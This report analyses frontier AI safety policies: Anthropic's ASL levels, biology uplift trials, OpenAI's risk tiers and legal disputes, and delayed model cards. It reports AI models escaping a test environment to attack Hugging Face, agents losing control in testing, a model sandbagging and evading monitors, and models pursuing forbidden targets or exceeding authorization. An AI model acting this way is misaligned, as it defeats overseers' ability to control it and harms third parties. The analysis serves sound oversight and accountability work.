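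No set of tests can prove that a model lacks an ability, so the developer has to choose how strictly to read the rule. A developer that read it very strictly could never keep a capable model at ASL-2, while one that read it leniently could do so on thin evidence. This choice mattered for Sonnet 4. Deloitte's experts found it similar to Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4, and Anthropic decided that it had not improved enough to need ASL-3. The company planned further tests but did not expect them to change the decision.

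This judgement was reasonable, but it relied heavily on comparison with Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had cleared with some hesitation. When it released that model, the company acknowledged a very real possibility that its next models would need more protection. A developer that clears each model by comparing it with the last can cross a threshold in small steps. Anthropic warned of this "frog-boiling" effect in its test of biological engineering and declined to treat similar scores as strong evidence of safety.

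Caution is also much easier when the safeguards already exist. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began implementing them to prepare for future models, although Sonnet 3.7 did not require them. A developer with no safeguards ready would have to delay its release, which would give it a strong incentive to find its test results reassuring. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, makes a similar argument in a post for METR (2026). Classifiers for weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waits for a trial to prove it needs them will have them too late.

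### What ASL-3 added

The main addition was a set of classifiers that checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow class of harmful material about CBRN weapons. ASL-2 already called for automated detection of misuse, but the new classifiers could stop an answer before it reached the user, even if the model did not refuse. Anthropic also paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers, searched past conversations for successful attacks, and planned to use examples of new attacks to retrain the system quickly.

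Anthropic deliberately limited the purpose of these measures to preventing long, connected help with a weapons project, especially through a universal jailbreak. It did not design ASL-3 to stop someone from extracting a single well-known fact, or to deal with other kinds of harm.

The effect on ordinary test prompts was correspondingly small. Without the new safeguards, Opus 4 gave a harmless response to 98.43% of requests that clearly broke the usage policy; with them, the rate was 98.76%. Anthropic found that the improvement came from biology, where the safeguards blocked every harmful answer when it reran the prompts. But these were simple one-off requests, so the result is little evidence of how the safeguards would perform against a patient attacker.

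The other half of the standard protects the model's weights from theft. Anthropic put in place more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the weights. It also began limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are very large files, a thief would have to either create a conspicuous burst of traffic or copy them slowly, and both give security staff a chance to intervene.

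### From a ratio to expected harm

A ratio such as 2.53 doesn't show how many more attacks would succeed. A simple formula makes the missing quantities visible:

extra expected successes = N × (p1 − p0) × (1 − s).

N is the number of attempts, p0 is the chance of success without the model, p1 is the chance with it, and s is the share of the added help that safeguards stop.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 200 attempts, each with a 1% chance of success without the model and a 2.5% chance with it. With no effective safeguards, the model adds 200 × 0.015 = 3 expected successes. If safeguards stop 90% of the added help, it adds 0.3. The next table keeps the ratio of the two chances at 2.5 and varies the chance of success without the model.

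| Chance without the model (p0) | Chance with the model (p1) | Extra successes, s = 0 | Extra successes, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.025% | 0.03 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 3 | 0.3 |
| 10% | 25% | 30 | 3 |

The harm implied by an uplift ratio of 2.5 can vary a thousandfold, depending on a novice's chance of success without the model. Even a large ratio adds little risk when the task is nearly impossible for a novice, but a ratio of 2.5 is alarming when the task is already feasible. The starting chance is therefore the most important number, and a developer that publishes only the ratio omits it.

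Anthropic's trial does not provide that number either. The control group's 25% was an average grade for written plans, not a probability of building a weapon. Every participant made critical errors, so the real chance could have been close to zero in all three groups. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure how uplift in a test translates into the real world and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

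Forecasters have also treated trial uplift and real-world risk as different quantities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the laboratory trial with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

A classifier raises s, and removing dangerous material from a model's training might lower p1, but publishing a card changes the terms in the formula only if someone acts on the card.

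The value of s is also hard to estimate because it depends on the user. Zhang and colleagues reported that 89.6% of their participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards, and took this as evidence that the safeguards of 2025 did little to hinder misuse. That conclusion may be too strong, since participants who never mentioned a refusal may never have encountered one, and some of the questions came from general science tests. But the finding is a good reason not to assume that refusal training alone gives a high s.

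### Novices in the laboratory

Anthropic called written plans a much weaker proxy for real-world scenarios, which also depend on hands-on skill and access to materials. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues tested hands-on skill in the largest public trial of its kind. Earlier laboratory studies were short or had at most ten participants.

The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Half, chosen at random, used the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. The other half used the internet with AI tools blocked. Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had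 used AI. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and was consulted on the design but had no authority over it.

Only nine people finished the core sequence of tasks, with almost no difference between the groups. The clearest sign of a benefit was in cell culture, the work of keeping living cells healthy over several days. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but chance could plausibly explain the gap. Among the 128 people who attended almost every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%. That difference is statistically significant but less trustworthy, because excluding people after random assignment can make the groups differ in other ways.

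The low completion rates severely weaken the main result. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Only about 6% of participants succeeded, so the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds. For the core sequence, the confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's runs from about 0.25 to 2.62. The result is therefore consistent with AI lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or multiplying it by 2.5, as in the invented example.

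The researchers also supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks, so a real project would be harder. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model, and a determined attacker might learn to use the tools better. The heaviest AI users, however, were no more successful at cell culture than the others. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because watching someone handle cells teaches things that text does not.

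### Novices at the computer

The computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues found a large benefit, but its design was less uniform. The novices worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours allowed for some sets. The 47 participants with technical backgrounds were randomly assigned to work with or without AI and typically completed one long task. The other ten, from fields such as English and philosophy, alternated between working with and without AI as they answered written questions. No one could be blinded to the use of AI, and the researchers could not rule out that some control participants used it secretly.

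The headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, or roughly three and a half times. On the virology questions with images, the same test that Anthropic had used, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

One exception was a long virology task, on which novices without AI scored 58.2% and those with it scored 53.4%, a difference too small to mean much. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that this removed the main advantage of having a model. Part of the uplift on other tasks may therefore come from finding the right source quickly. This explanation is tentative, because the team had also accidentally left out part of the instructions for the virology task.

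The novices were still unreliable despite their higher scores. Even when participants with AI reported complete confidence in an answer, they averaged only about 45%. Errors matter more in a laboratory than in a quiz, because one mistake can ruin weeks of work and a novice may not know which step went wrong.

### Why the results differ and what "little uplift" can mean

The idea that AI can supply knowledge but not practical skill only partly explains why the models did not uplift novices in the laboratory trial. Christopher Rodriguez and colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio worked with RAND to analyse the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports that the models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong materials and methods. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so some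 of the failures in 2025 came from errors that newer systems are less likely to make.

Inexperience is also a weaker barrier than it sounds. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only foundational laboratory skills. The control group in the laboratory trial gives this some support. More than half of those novices learned to keep cells alive without AI or a teacher, which researchers had expected to be difficult. But far fewer completed the whole sequence, and a real attacker would need to do more than that.

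*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review from September 2026, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. CBRN-3 also concerns people with roughly this level of training. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit of AI, but they could check this only for cell culture, and nearly all their participants were beginners.

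These differences make a claim of "little uplift" almost impossible to interpret on its own. With models from the same few months of 2025, one developer could truthfully report no significant improvement in completing laboratory work, and another could report that novices became more than three times as accurate. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a primary term for such studies because the word specifies neither the design nor the quantity measured. A useful model card would name the users, the task, the comparison group and the exact model, and give the range of effects consistent with the data. The STREAM standard calls for much of this detail.

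A claim of little uplift also goes out of date quickly. AI companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, and developers launched four new frontier models during the laboratory trial. Righetti told METR's readers that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and that skilled staff were harder to find than money. He proposes running large trials about twice a year to check the faster tests companies use for each release. This would work for a model like Opus 4, because Anthropic can add safeguards after a worrying result, but not for a release the developer cannot reverse.

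## OpenAI's risk tiers and its system cards

OpenAI once had a named level for models like those that Anthropic kept under ASL-2. In the first version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, the company rated models low, medium, high or critical. It dropped the two lower levels in April 2025. In May 2026 it added a separate document with three numbered tiers to meet new legal requirements in California and the European Union. Models at the intermediate risk level no longer have their own label, but OpenAI still tests them and usually describes the results in a system card.

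### The medium level

The 2023 framework covered four risks: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion, and model autonomy, which includes a model's ability to copy itself and operate without human help. OpenAI scored each model on each risk both with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if every score with safeguards was medium or lower. If any of these scores was high, OpenAI could keep developing the model, but if any was critical, it had to stop.

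A model could therefore be released only if its score was medium or lower. A more capable model could still qualify if refusal training, filters or restricted access lowered its score enough. The weakness of this design was that the deciding score combined what the model could do with how well its safeguards worked. If someone later found a reliable jailbreak, a "medium" rating would be wrong even though the model hadn't changed.

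OpenAI rated a model medium for biological weapons if it gave meaningful help to experts who wanted to make a known threat, and high if it gave such help to people with only basic training. The medium rating covered a wide range of capability. In February 2025, OpenAI gave deep research, a tool that searches the web and writes long reports, the same medium rating as o1-preview. It also warned that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, but readers had to find that warning in the text of the card.

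### What remains below High

OpenAI removed the low and medium levels in April 2025, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. It kept the High and Critical levels, which apply to biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Before release, a model with High capability needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs them during development.

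OpenAI also stopped scoring models with their safeguards in place. It now rates the capability first, which keeps the description of a model separate from the limits on its use. An internal Safety Advisory Group then considers whether the safeguards are good enough and advises the company's leaders, who make the decision. The 2023 rule already allowed OpenAI to release a dangerous model once safeguards had lowered its score, so allowing the release of a "High" model is not clearly a relaxation. OpenAI loosened its policy more clearly with a clause that lets it reduce its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic reserved a similar right in a footnote.

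OpenAI's reason for dropping "medium" is fair, because no safeguard depended on whether a model was rated low or medium. But outsiders could also use the label to see that a model had moved closer to a dangerous level of capability. OpenAI removed it two months after the warning about deep research and three months before it first treated a product, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology. A formal early signal would have been especially useful during that period.

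The cards still contain much of the evidence behind a rating below High. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), for example, states that this coding model does not reach High for self-improvement. It also explains that the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, stayed below High in cybersecurity because it was not consistent enough across repeated operations. This explanation is more informative than the word "medium" because it identifies the missing ability.

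The biological results in the same card are harder to interpret. Every model scored below the median expert (42%) on questions about faults in published laboratory procedures, but above the median expert on virology questions with images. GPT-5.3-Codex refused or gave a limited answer to 8.3% of the questions on practical laboratory knowledge. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts such refusals as correct answers so that safety training does not make the model look less capable than it is.

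Some safeguards apply whatever the rating. OpenAI's coding agents work in a sandbox, an isolated environment that by default lets the agent edit only files in the user's current project. The sandbox has no network access by default, but users can allow particular websites. OpenAI described the same kind of network controls, along with safety training against harmful tasks, in its card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was below High in cybersecurity. The company also tests whether its models produce content its policies forbid, and it trained GPT-5.3-Codex not to overwrite a user's changes.

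These measures come from OpenAI's general product and safety work. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent of the ASL-2 list, so it sets no minimum for a model rated below High in every category. OpenAI was therefore able to release GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. Many models get stronger protection because OpenAI rates each risk separately. The GPT-5 series, for instance, had High safeguards for biology while its earlier models were still below High in cybersecurity.

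### Three tiers for regulators

On May 28, OpenAI (2026) announced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it said explains how its practices align with new laws. It said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The *Frontier Governance Framework* names four risks: cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines severe harm to include a single incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It sets three tiers for each risk except harmful manipulation, which OpenAI considers too new for tiers and expects to manage mainly by monitoring how people use its products.

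Above the lowest level, the CBRN tiers cover only biological and chemical threats. OpenAI prioritizes biology because of its potential severity, and argues that it cannot fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. In Tier 1, a model offers "minimal advantage compared to publicly available information or search engines", or gives "minor uplift or lowers barriers to experts". In Tier 2, it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that "enables them to create known biological or chemical threats". OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures counterfactual assistance, or uplift, by comparing the model with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021.

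Tier 2 has the same definition as High in the 2025 Preparedness Framework, including its references to novices and a 2021 baseline. The next table shows how the levels for biological and chemical threats roughly correspond.

| What the model can do | 2023 level | 2025 level | 2026 tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add little to a search engine | Low | None | Tier 1 |
| Help experts make a known threat | Medium | None | Tier 1 |
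| Enable people with basic training to make a known threat | High | High | Tier 2 |
| Enable experts to make a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process without people | Critical | Critical | Tier 3 |

Tier 2 is the middle tier by number, but it begins at the capability threshold. The old medium level is now part of Tier 1. OpenAI's examples for Tier 1 include a model that finds relevant scientific papers and one that gives step-by-step guidance with specific parameters. To an expert, these are very different kinds of help. A model that greatly assists experts but not novices would seem to fit only in Tier 1, although "minor uplift" would describe it poorly.

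The two tiers also use different baselines. In a hypothetical example, novices succeed at a harmless laboratory task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 40% with today's free tools and 42% with a new model. The model improves on what is publicly available by two percentage points, which fits Tier 1, and on the tools of 2021 by 37 points, which could fit Tier 2. The framework has no rule for this case. The cautious choice would be Tier 2, since the tiers exist to identify dangerous abilities.

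The cyber tiers follow the same pattern. A Tier 1 model gives help equivalent to public resources, or material technical help with known attack methods. A Tier 2 model removes bottlenecks for small organisations, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. The definition of High that OpenAI quotes in the GPT-5.3-Codex card is nearly the same, but doesn't mention small organisations. A Tier 3 model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal.

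The loss-of-control tiers have no close counterpart in the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI describes them as exploratory except where they concern self-improvement. They combine a model's skill with its ability to deceive:

- **Tier 1:** The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts. It deceives people only in narrow scenarios in which testers heavily prompt it to.
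- **Tier 2:** The model roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks. It can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.
- **Tier 3:** The model outperforms the best experts on most complex projects and works alone for long periods. Monitoring cannot reliably detect whether it is evading human control.

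Models do not necessarily become more deceptive as they become more skilled. OpenAI does not explain which tier would apply to a model that could do expert work for days and still be easy to monitor.

### Reports, reviews and safeguards

OpenAI documents its risk assessment for each model covered by the Frontier Governance Framework in a Model Report, known in California law as a transparency report. It also publishes details in a system card or elsewhere when the model launches. If a model is subject to the EU's AI Act and OpenAI has reasonable grounds to think its case for accepting the risk no longer holds, OpenAI reassesses the model and updates the report as appropriate. Such grounds could include further training, a new product built around the model or a serious incident.

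Every six months, OpenAI also decides whether to update the reports for its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU Code of Practice. The exception for an upcoming release is practical, but a company that releases models quickly could rely on it often. The review does not cover weaker models, so a model at the intermediate level may keep its original report unless something prompts a reassessment.

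OpenAI may run lighter evaluations between full assessments, for instance when it releases an updated model or suspects that the risk has changed. The results help it decide whether a model needs more safeguards or a new report. These evaluations are a sensible way to catch gradual change, but the framework lets OpenAI decide whether to run them.

In section 2.3 of its framework, OpenAI commits to weighing the remaining risk in light of safeguards "proportionate to the level of risk". In section 2.5, it commits to tailoring its measures to the model's capability and deployment, and to not deploying a model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It must also write down why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. Press accounts have overstated what the tiers require. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with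 latest model releases*, described OpenAI as committed to different mitigations for each tier, but the framework contains no such list.

This approach has an advantage over a fixed list, because a coding agent and a chatbot with the same biological knowledge may need different protections. The drawback, as with Anthropic's decision to drop its list, is that outsiders have nothing specific to check a Tier 1 release against. The Preparedness Framework avoids this problem for High and Critical models by tying required safeguards to each level. For a model in the old medium range, neither document names any safeguard that OpenAI must apply.

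### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on February 5, 2026, as the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. In the system card, the company explained that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold but could not rule it out. OpenAI had identified three skills that past severe attacks required, and it used a separate test for each:

- **Finding and exploiting flaws.** The model attempted professional-level security puzzles.
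- **Consistency.** It tried to break into web applications with known kinds of flaws, and succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 87% for GPT-5.2-Codex.
- **Complete operations.** It carried out attacks with many steps on a simulated network.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three cut-offs. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for High, because the simulated networks had no defenders and were tidier than real ones. It treated the model as High anyway, a cautious decision similar to Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4.

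The rating brought new limits on use. Fortune (2026) reported at the launch that paying users could use the model for everyday programming, while OpenAI held back full automated access and restricted high-risk security work to vetted professionals. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, individual users could verify their identity to do such work, and companies could apply on behalf of a whole team. Users who lost access to the model because of the new checks could regain it by joining the same programme.

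The Preparedness Framework also requires safeguards against misalignment at the High level in cybersecurity, in case the model itself deceives its developers, hides its abilities or sabotages safety research. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, the company may have broken SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

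OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the wording was "ambiguous" but argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had stated this interpretation in the system card. The company's tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, although OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy of this kind. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

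OpenAI's interpretation makes some sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to cause harm on its own. But the company applied different standards of proof to the same model. It assumed the model had the dangerous cybersecurity ability because it could not rule that out, but assumed the model lacked the autonomy ability because indirect tests had not demonstrated it. OpenAI also clarified the rule in the system card for the model that raised the question, when it could have amended the framework beforehand. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

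In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented the same safeguards, its protections against misalignment for large-scale internal use. The attack makes OpenAI's narrow reading of the requirement look less prudent, because the harm came from models that OpenAI was using internally, before any card or release decision. It doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was unsafe or that its release broke the law.

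### The missing tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of at least three violations of SB 53. Since publishing the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI had released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full version in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to Forlini, none of the three system cards mentioned the new tiers or had sections that matched the framework's four risks. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

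OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance. It told Fortune that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks, that the Preparedness Framework remains its foundation, and that the newer document describes how its practices align with specific legal requirements. OpenAI did not place any of the models in a tier in this reply.

The text of the Frontier Governance Framework partly supports both sides. OpenAI promises to review the tiers for each risk before it accepts the remaining risk, and to publish details of its assessments at launch. But it uses the tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it never expressly promises to include a tier in each card. Harmful manipulation also has no tiers, so the cards could not have included one for that risk.

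For two of the risks, a reader can work out the missing tier from the Preparedness ratings.

| Risk | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | High, so Tier 2 | Critical, so Tier 3 |
| Biological and chemical weapons | High, so Tier 2 | High, so Tier 2 |
| Loss of control | No matching rating | No matching rating |

The complaint is therefore mostly about labels in biology and cybersecurity, where the cards contain detailed evidence. In the Astra card, OpenAI reports a perfect score on a public test of exploiting software flaws but warns that the model may have remembered some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and used another that it recalled. OpenAI then built a new version of the test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws during that test. The security firm Irregular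 also tested Astra on 226 challenges. It solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the GPT-5.6 family, but did not succeed against any fully hardened target. Readers who doubt the Critical rating can use these results to dispute it.

Loss of control is a more serious omission because the Preparedness Framework has no rating for it from which readers could infer the tier. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI reported that the model can deliberately underperform on tests without detection when testers push it to, and can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors during sabotage tasks. Tier 2 describes a model that can evade detection "reliably". Astra therefore seems to be near the line between Tier 1 and Tier 2, and OpenAI can judge which tier applies much better than its readers can.

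OpenAI stressed that these results came from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra generally broke fewer rules than its predecessor. In one experiment, the company planted tempting but forbidden targets in a difficult hacking exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after them in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging evidence about how Astra tends to behave, but the tiers concern what a model can do. Astra is also better than Sol at recognising when it is being tested, which may partly explain why it never went after the targets.

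Neither complaint appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53. California's attorney general did sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Johnson (2026) reported on November 16 in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*. The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, not SB 53. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to provide details about all the incidents. If a court accepts these claims, developers could face liability for inaccurate safety statements under laws much older and broader than SB 53. The case might not settle whether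 OpenAI had to publish its tiers.

### When test results changed the decision

OpenAI's tests have changed its plans at least twice since the Hugging Face attack. In August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published later that month, cited both the attack and early Astra results as signs of growing risk. OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), and its new monitoring added about 20% to computing costs.

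OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, and the company released the model two days later with stronger protections. These included closer monitoring of the model's reasoning and an alignment test that a model must pass before OpenAI's own staff can use it. The rating affected both how OpenAI developed the model and how it released it.

At the end of September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to the original Astra. *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns* (Parks, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for "staying within scope and authorization". Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had praised the original Astra for improving on this kind of behaviour. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next, even within the same family, which is a reason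 to be wary of light testing for updated models.

The cancellation also shows that OpenAI is willing to give up a release when a model performs badly. But the levels in the Preparedness Framework are based on dangerous capabilities, and GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of how it behaved. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks sets a limit on how often a model may exceed its instructions. Outsiders know that the model fell short of a standard, but they cannot look it up or check whether OpenAI applies it to every release.

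## Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4: late, missing and short cards

The leading AI developers have also promised governments that they would report on their new models. In 2025, Google published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks after opening the model to the public, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one, and Elon Musk's xAI took six weeks to publish one for Grok 4.

### The promises

At the White House in July 2023, Google and other companies promised to publish a report for every major public release more powerful than the state of the art at the time. The reports were to include safety evaluations (including those for dangerous capabilities, where it is responsible to disclose them), significant limitations, effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). Google accepted a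 similar code of conduct from the G7 countries that October.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities, limits and inappropriate uses, and to explain how governments and other outsiders help assess the risks. A company could withhold details that would increase risk or expose commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit, but was still supposed to share them with its home government. xAI signed in Seoul but had not publicly joined the White House pledge, according to *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025).

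Both sets of promises were voluntary, and neither included a deadline for a model's report. They also covered only the most advanced models, so a model at the intermediate risk level could easily fall outside both.

| Model | Public launch | First card | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | A 17-page version by 9 May and a longer report in late June |
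| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | None | Some safety scores when the model reached ChatGPT |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | Cards for later Grok models |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

*Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, reconstructs the first weeks after Gemini 2.5 Pro's release. From 25 March anyone could use the model for free, but Google had published nothing about its safety tests. On 2 April the company told Fortune that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, Google's head of product for Gemini said the card was missing because the company considered the release "experimental".

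Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* on 16 April 2025. The card listed tests under the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy on severe risks, but gave no results, and Google promised a separate report on dangerous capabilities "soon". The card gave other safety scores only as changes from an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, such as a 3.6-point fall in rule-breaking text answers, so readers could not tell how often either model broke the rules.

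Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the document "meager". Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that he suspected Google had released the model before finishing its safety tests. He also raised the possibility that Google had the results and was holding them back until the full launch. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had broken its commitments and that a fuller technical report would come with the final version.

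By 9 May Google had added the missing results. The company compares each model with capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels", and with lower alert thresholds that give early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but it crossed the alert threshold for helping people carry out serious cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and speeding up its work on safeguards.

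Google's findings on CBRN weapons for Gemini 2.5 Pro fit the intermediate risk level almost exactly. Google concluded that the model gave "incremental uplift" over open-source search and might lower barriers at several stages for people with few resources. It stayed below the threshold because it did not consistently or completely get them past the key bottlenecks. The model had been publicly available for more than a month when Google published this assessment.

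The two versions also differ on timing. In April, Google listed the framework's tests among evaluations "held prior to release". In May it removed those words and explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0, the previous generation, had given it confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach a critical level. Google does not date its tests of Gemini 2.5, so the change doesn't prove that they came after the release, but it makes Bankston's first suspicion more plausible. Google's forecast was right, but Gemini 2.5 already had no safety margin left in one area of cybersecurity, which is a good reason to test before opening access.

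Google also changed its figures for the same March model. The reported improvement in text safety rose from 3.6 to 7 points, while the improvement on questions with images fell from 4.2 to 0.8. Google said it had improved its tests and that the new results were not comparable with the old ones. That is a legitimate reason, but it shows how little an outsider could learn from the original figures.

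In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that called the delay "a troubling breach of trust". According to *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025), they wanted Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their work. Google answered that it was meeting its commitments and that its testers included the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. However, it had told Time magazine that it gave the institute the model only after the March release.

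PauseAI, which published the letter, accused Google of breaking two of the Seoul commitments. It has a strong case on the commitment to explain the role of governments, because Google had declined for months to answer direct questions about it. The other commitment required companies to assess a model's risks before deployment but did not require them to publish the assessment by then, and PauseAI claimed only that Google had violated its "spirit".

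### GPT-4.1

OpenAI published no card for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because reasoning models such as o3 and o4-mini beat it on many tests. OpenAI released those two models on 16 April 2025 with a shared card.

Kahn and Nolan pointed out that OpenAI was also promoting GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. In *GPT-4.1*, for instance, OpenAI reported that paid graders preferred the new model's websites to GPT-4o's 80% of the time. OpenAI had found some risks in GPT-4o, though below the level at which it would withhold a model. Without new results, outsiders could not know whether GPT-4.1 was closer to that level or above it.

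Some safety scores for GPT-4.1 became public when OpenAI added the model to ChatGPT. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reported that the model scored 0.96 on jailbreak prompts written by people but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. It did worse there than both o3 and the small, cheap GPT-4o-mini.

### Grok 4

Musk presented Grok 4 in an hour-long demonstration on 9 July 2025. Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) quotes him calling it "better than Ph.D. level". Nobody in the demonstration mentioned that an earlier version had produced antisemitic posts and called itself "MechaHitler" the day before.

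A week later xAI had still not published a card, and it did not answer Fortune's questions about whether one existed. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the omission "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Marks works for a competitor, but anyone could check that xAI had published nothing. Barak, an OpenAI researcher, overstated how unusual xAI was. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reports that he included the Chinese company DeepSeek among developers that customarily publish such cards, but the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found no safety evaluations in the 22-page technical report on DeepSeek's R1 model.

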